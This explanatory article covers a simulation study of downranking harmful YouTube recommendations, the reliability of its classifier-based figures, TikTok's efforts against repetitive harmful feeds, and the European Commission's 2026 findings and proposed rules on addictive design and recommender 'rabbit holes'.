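Li and colleagues tested two ways for software to reject YouTube videos on the viewer's behalf, without YouTube's cooperation. Their program used a classifier to score the title and description of each recommended video for signs of hate, sexual content or physical harm, which included self-harm and dangerous challenges. The first method, downranking, sorted the list so the videos most likely to be harmful came last. The second, replacement, swapped videos above a certain score for randomly chosen harmless ones.

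Each simulated account first watched about 100 videos for 30 seconds each. Depending on the account, none, a quarter or half of these videos were harmful. The account then went through 30 rounds on either the homepage or the up-next list. In each round, the program collected YouTube's recommendations and changed the list, and the account picked a video to watch, favoring those near the top. Control accounts picked from the original list. Three kinds of history, two places and three treatments made 18 conditions, with 1,000 accounts in each.

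Li and colleagues counted the harmful videos in the list YouTube supplied, before the program changed it. Hiding a video could not by itself change the count, so they could see whether the recommender had responded to the safer choices. The table shows the change in the harmful share of the homepage over the 30 rounds, in percentage points.

| Harmful videos in the history | Original list | Replacement | Downranking |
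|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.5 | +2.3 | +0.8 |
| A quarter | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Half | −1.7 | −2.2 | −3.1 |

With downranking, accounts with some harmful videos in their history saw a fall of 0.9 points instead of a rise of 0.6. For accounts with none, downranking only slowed the increase. In all three rows, it improved on the original list by 1.4 to 1.7 points. Replacement did not significantly affect these changes. Li and colleagues suggest that random substitutes disrupted the recommender, whereas downranking led the accounts to harmless videos that matched their interests.

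#### The effect on the up-next list

In the up-next list, the harmful share fell by 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points in every condition, including those without any intervention, and neither method made a significant difference to the fall. By the last round, 0.9% of the original up-next recommendations were harmful, compared with 8.5% on the homepage, so there was much less for the program to improve.

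Across all 30 rounds combined, downranking reduced the harmful share of the up-next list. For accounts whose history was one-quarter harmful videos, the share fell from 1.06% to 0.80%, a relative reduction of about 25% but a difference of fewer than three videos in 1,000.

If autoplay played typical videos from these lists for 24 independent steps, the chance of at least one harmful video would fall from 23% to 18%. This estimate includes only the recommender's response to safer viewing. Reordering the list could have a much larger direct effect, because autoplay takes the first video, and downranking puts the video with the lowest harm score first. A harmful video would then play only if the classifier misjudged it or the list contained nothing safer.

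Li and colleagues didn't measure this direct effect. Their accounts chose from the whole list, and under the study's formula an account would pick the first of ten or more videos only about 10 to 15% of the time. A program that rearranges the list in a browser would have to control which video the player starts, or autoplay could still start YouTube's original choice. It would also have to work on phones and televisions, which account for most YouTube views.

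#### Doubts about the percentages

The absolute figures depend on a classifier that often flags harmless videos as harmful. In a test with 280 harmful and 280 harmless videos, it missed nine harmful ones and wrongly flagged 22 harmless ones, or 7.9%. At that rate, it would flag almost 8% of the videos on a homepage with no harmful videos, close to the 8.5% that the researchers measured. The false-alarm rate must have been much lower on the up-next list, where the classifier flagged fewer than 1% of all videos, but it could have been higher on the homepage. The comparisons between treatments are more reliable because they all used the same classifier. Even so, part of the improvement may be a drop in harmless videos with alarming titles.

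Li and colleagues also conclude that the overall reduction came mainly from less physical harm. Their figures don't support this, because they show each category's share of the harmful videos rather than of all recommendations. For accounts with a harmless history and no intervention, physical harm fell from 69% to 54% of the harmful videos on the homepage, but harmful videos rose from about 5% of recommendations to about 7.5%. Physical harm therefore rose slightly, from about 3.5% of recommendations to 4%.

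### Limiting repetition

Downranking scores videos one at a time, so it can't prevent harm from a long series of videos that are each acceptable. TikTok tries to break up such series with dispersion models, as YouTube does for teenagers. In its 2025 risk assessment for the European Union, TikTok acknowledged that repeated viewing may harm people's wellbeing even when every video follows the rules.

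*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) points out that the assessment doesn't state how much repetition the models allow. TikTok rated the remaining risk as medium, based partly on its removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those removals are poor evidence because dispersion deals with videos that TikTok has no reason to remove. A large number of removals doesn't show whether a teenager still gets five videos in a row about loneliness. TikTok also measured its user controls by how many people adopted them instead of how much they changed the feed.

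TikTok may have better evidence. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, Bloomberg reported on an internal review that described a control group of about 10% of TikTok's users, from whom the company had withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One member of the group, 16-year-old Chase Nasca, had watched a series of videos about sadness and suicide before he died by suicide in February 2022.

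With such a large control group, TikTok should be able to measure how much the changes reduced repetition. But the experiment left about a tenth of its users without a protection the company had already developed. American senators demanded answers from TikTok about the case in August 2026.

### The European Commission's findings against TikTok

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their recommenders create and take effective measures against them. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. The February and November findings dealt with the design of the app and its recommendations, and the July findings concerned the protection of minors' accounts.

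#### February: addictive design

The European Commission's February findings, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), named autoplay, infinite scroll, push notifications and the personalised recommender as addictive features. The Commission argued that constant new content puts users into "autopilot mode" and said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, and noted that parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls.

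The Commission wants TikTok to change the basic design of its service, for example by gradually disabling infinite scroll, adding effective screen-time breaks (including at night) and adapting the recommender. It based its view on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and answers to the Commission's questions, as well as scientific research and interviews with experts on subjects such as behavioural addiction.

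Most of these demands concern how much people watch, so TikTok could satisfy many of them without making its recommendations more suitable. The form of the breaks would also matter. The celebrity videos that Luo and colleagues studied told people to go to sleep, but late-night use went up. A break that stops the feed might work better than another video in it.

A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said the company would challenge them by every means available (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

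#### November: repeated similar videos

The findings of 6 November concern what the feed recommends. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* argued that TikTok shows people more of whatever they interact with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. It concluded that TikTok had neither properly assessed this risk nor done enough to reduce it.

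Officials told Martin and other journalists that they had deliberately examined videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos and those from the weight-loss trend SkinnyTok. The Commission obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. It concluded that TikTok's dispersion techniques are ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that "Not interested" stops working after a while.

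The last conclusion seems less favourable than Kaplan and colleagues' results, but both could be right. Their test of rejecting a topic lasted 200 videos, while a Commission official spoke of chains of hundreds or thousands. They also didn't test videos about sadness, for which the button may work less well. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, which is reasonable but prevents other researchers from checking the conclusions or finding out how large the effects are.

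The European Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to preferences that users state explicitly, stop basing recommendations on viewing time, and make its controls more accessible (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

Ending the reliance on viewing time would be the most radical of these. The recommender would no longer mistake it for interest when a video plays to a sleeping viewer, or when someone watches for longer because they are trying to report it. But this wouldn't protect a boy who presses like on videos about extreme diets, because the recommender would still use explicit signals such as likes. Someone who never presses any button would give the recommender very little information and might just get whatever is popular, which could be better or worse for them.

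TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see. TikTok can respond to the evidence before the Commission makes a final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of annual revenue. Stokel-Walker applies this to TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in revenue in 2025, and on that basis the fine could be up to $11 billion.

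### Rules for every platform

The Commission also introduced the KIDS Act in September 2026. It would apply beyond TikTok and prohibit platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. A platform might comply by adding one other signal, so the effect would depend on how much weight the law required platforms to give it.

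The proposal for the Digital Fairness Act followed on 11 November. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would let users turn off addictive features. Isola, writing two days earlier, expected such a rule to cover autoplay and infinite scroll. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have not yet taken positions on the proposal, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances in the proposal but doubt whether it would protect consumers effectively.

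Requiring an autoplay off switch would change little on YouTube, which has had one since 2014. It would matter more on TikTok, where automatic play is part of the format. On either platform, people would have to know about the switch and use it. In Liu and colleagues' survey, 44% of YouTube users didn't know about the button that worked best. A rule that turned autoplay off by default would also reach people who never open the settings.
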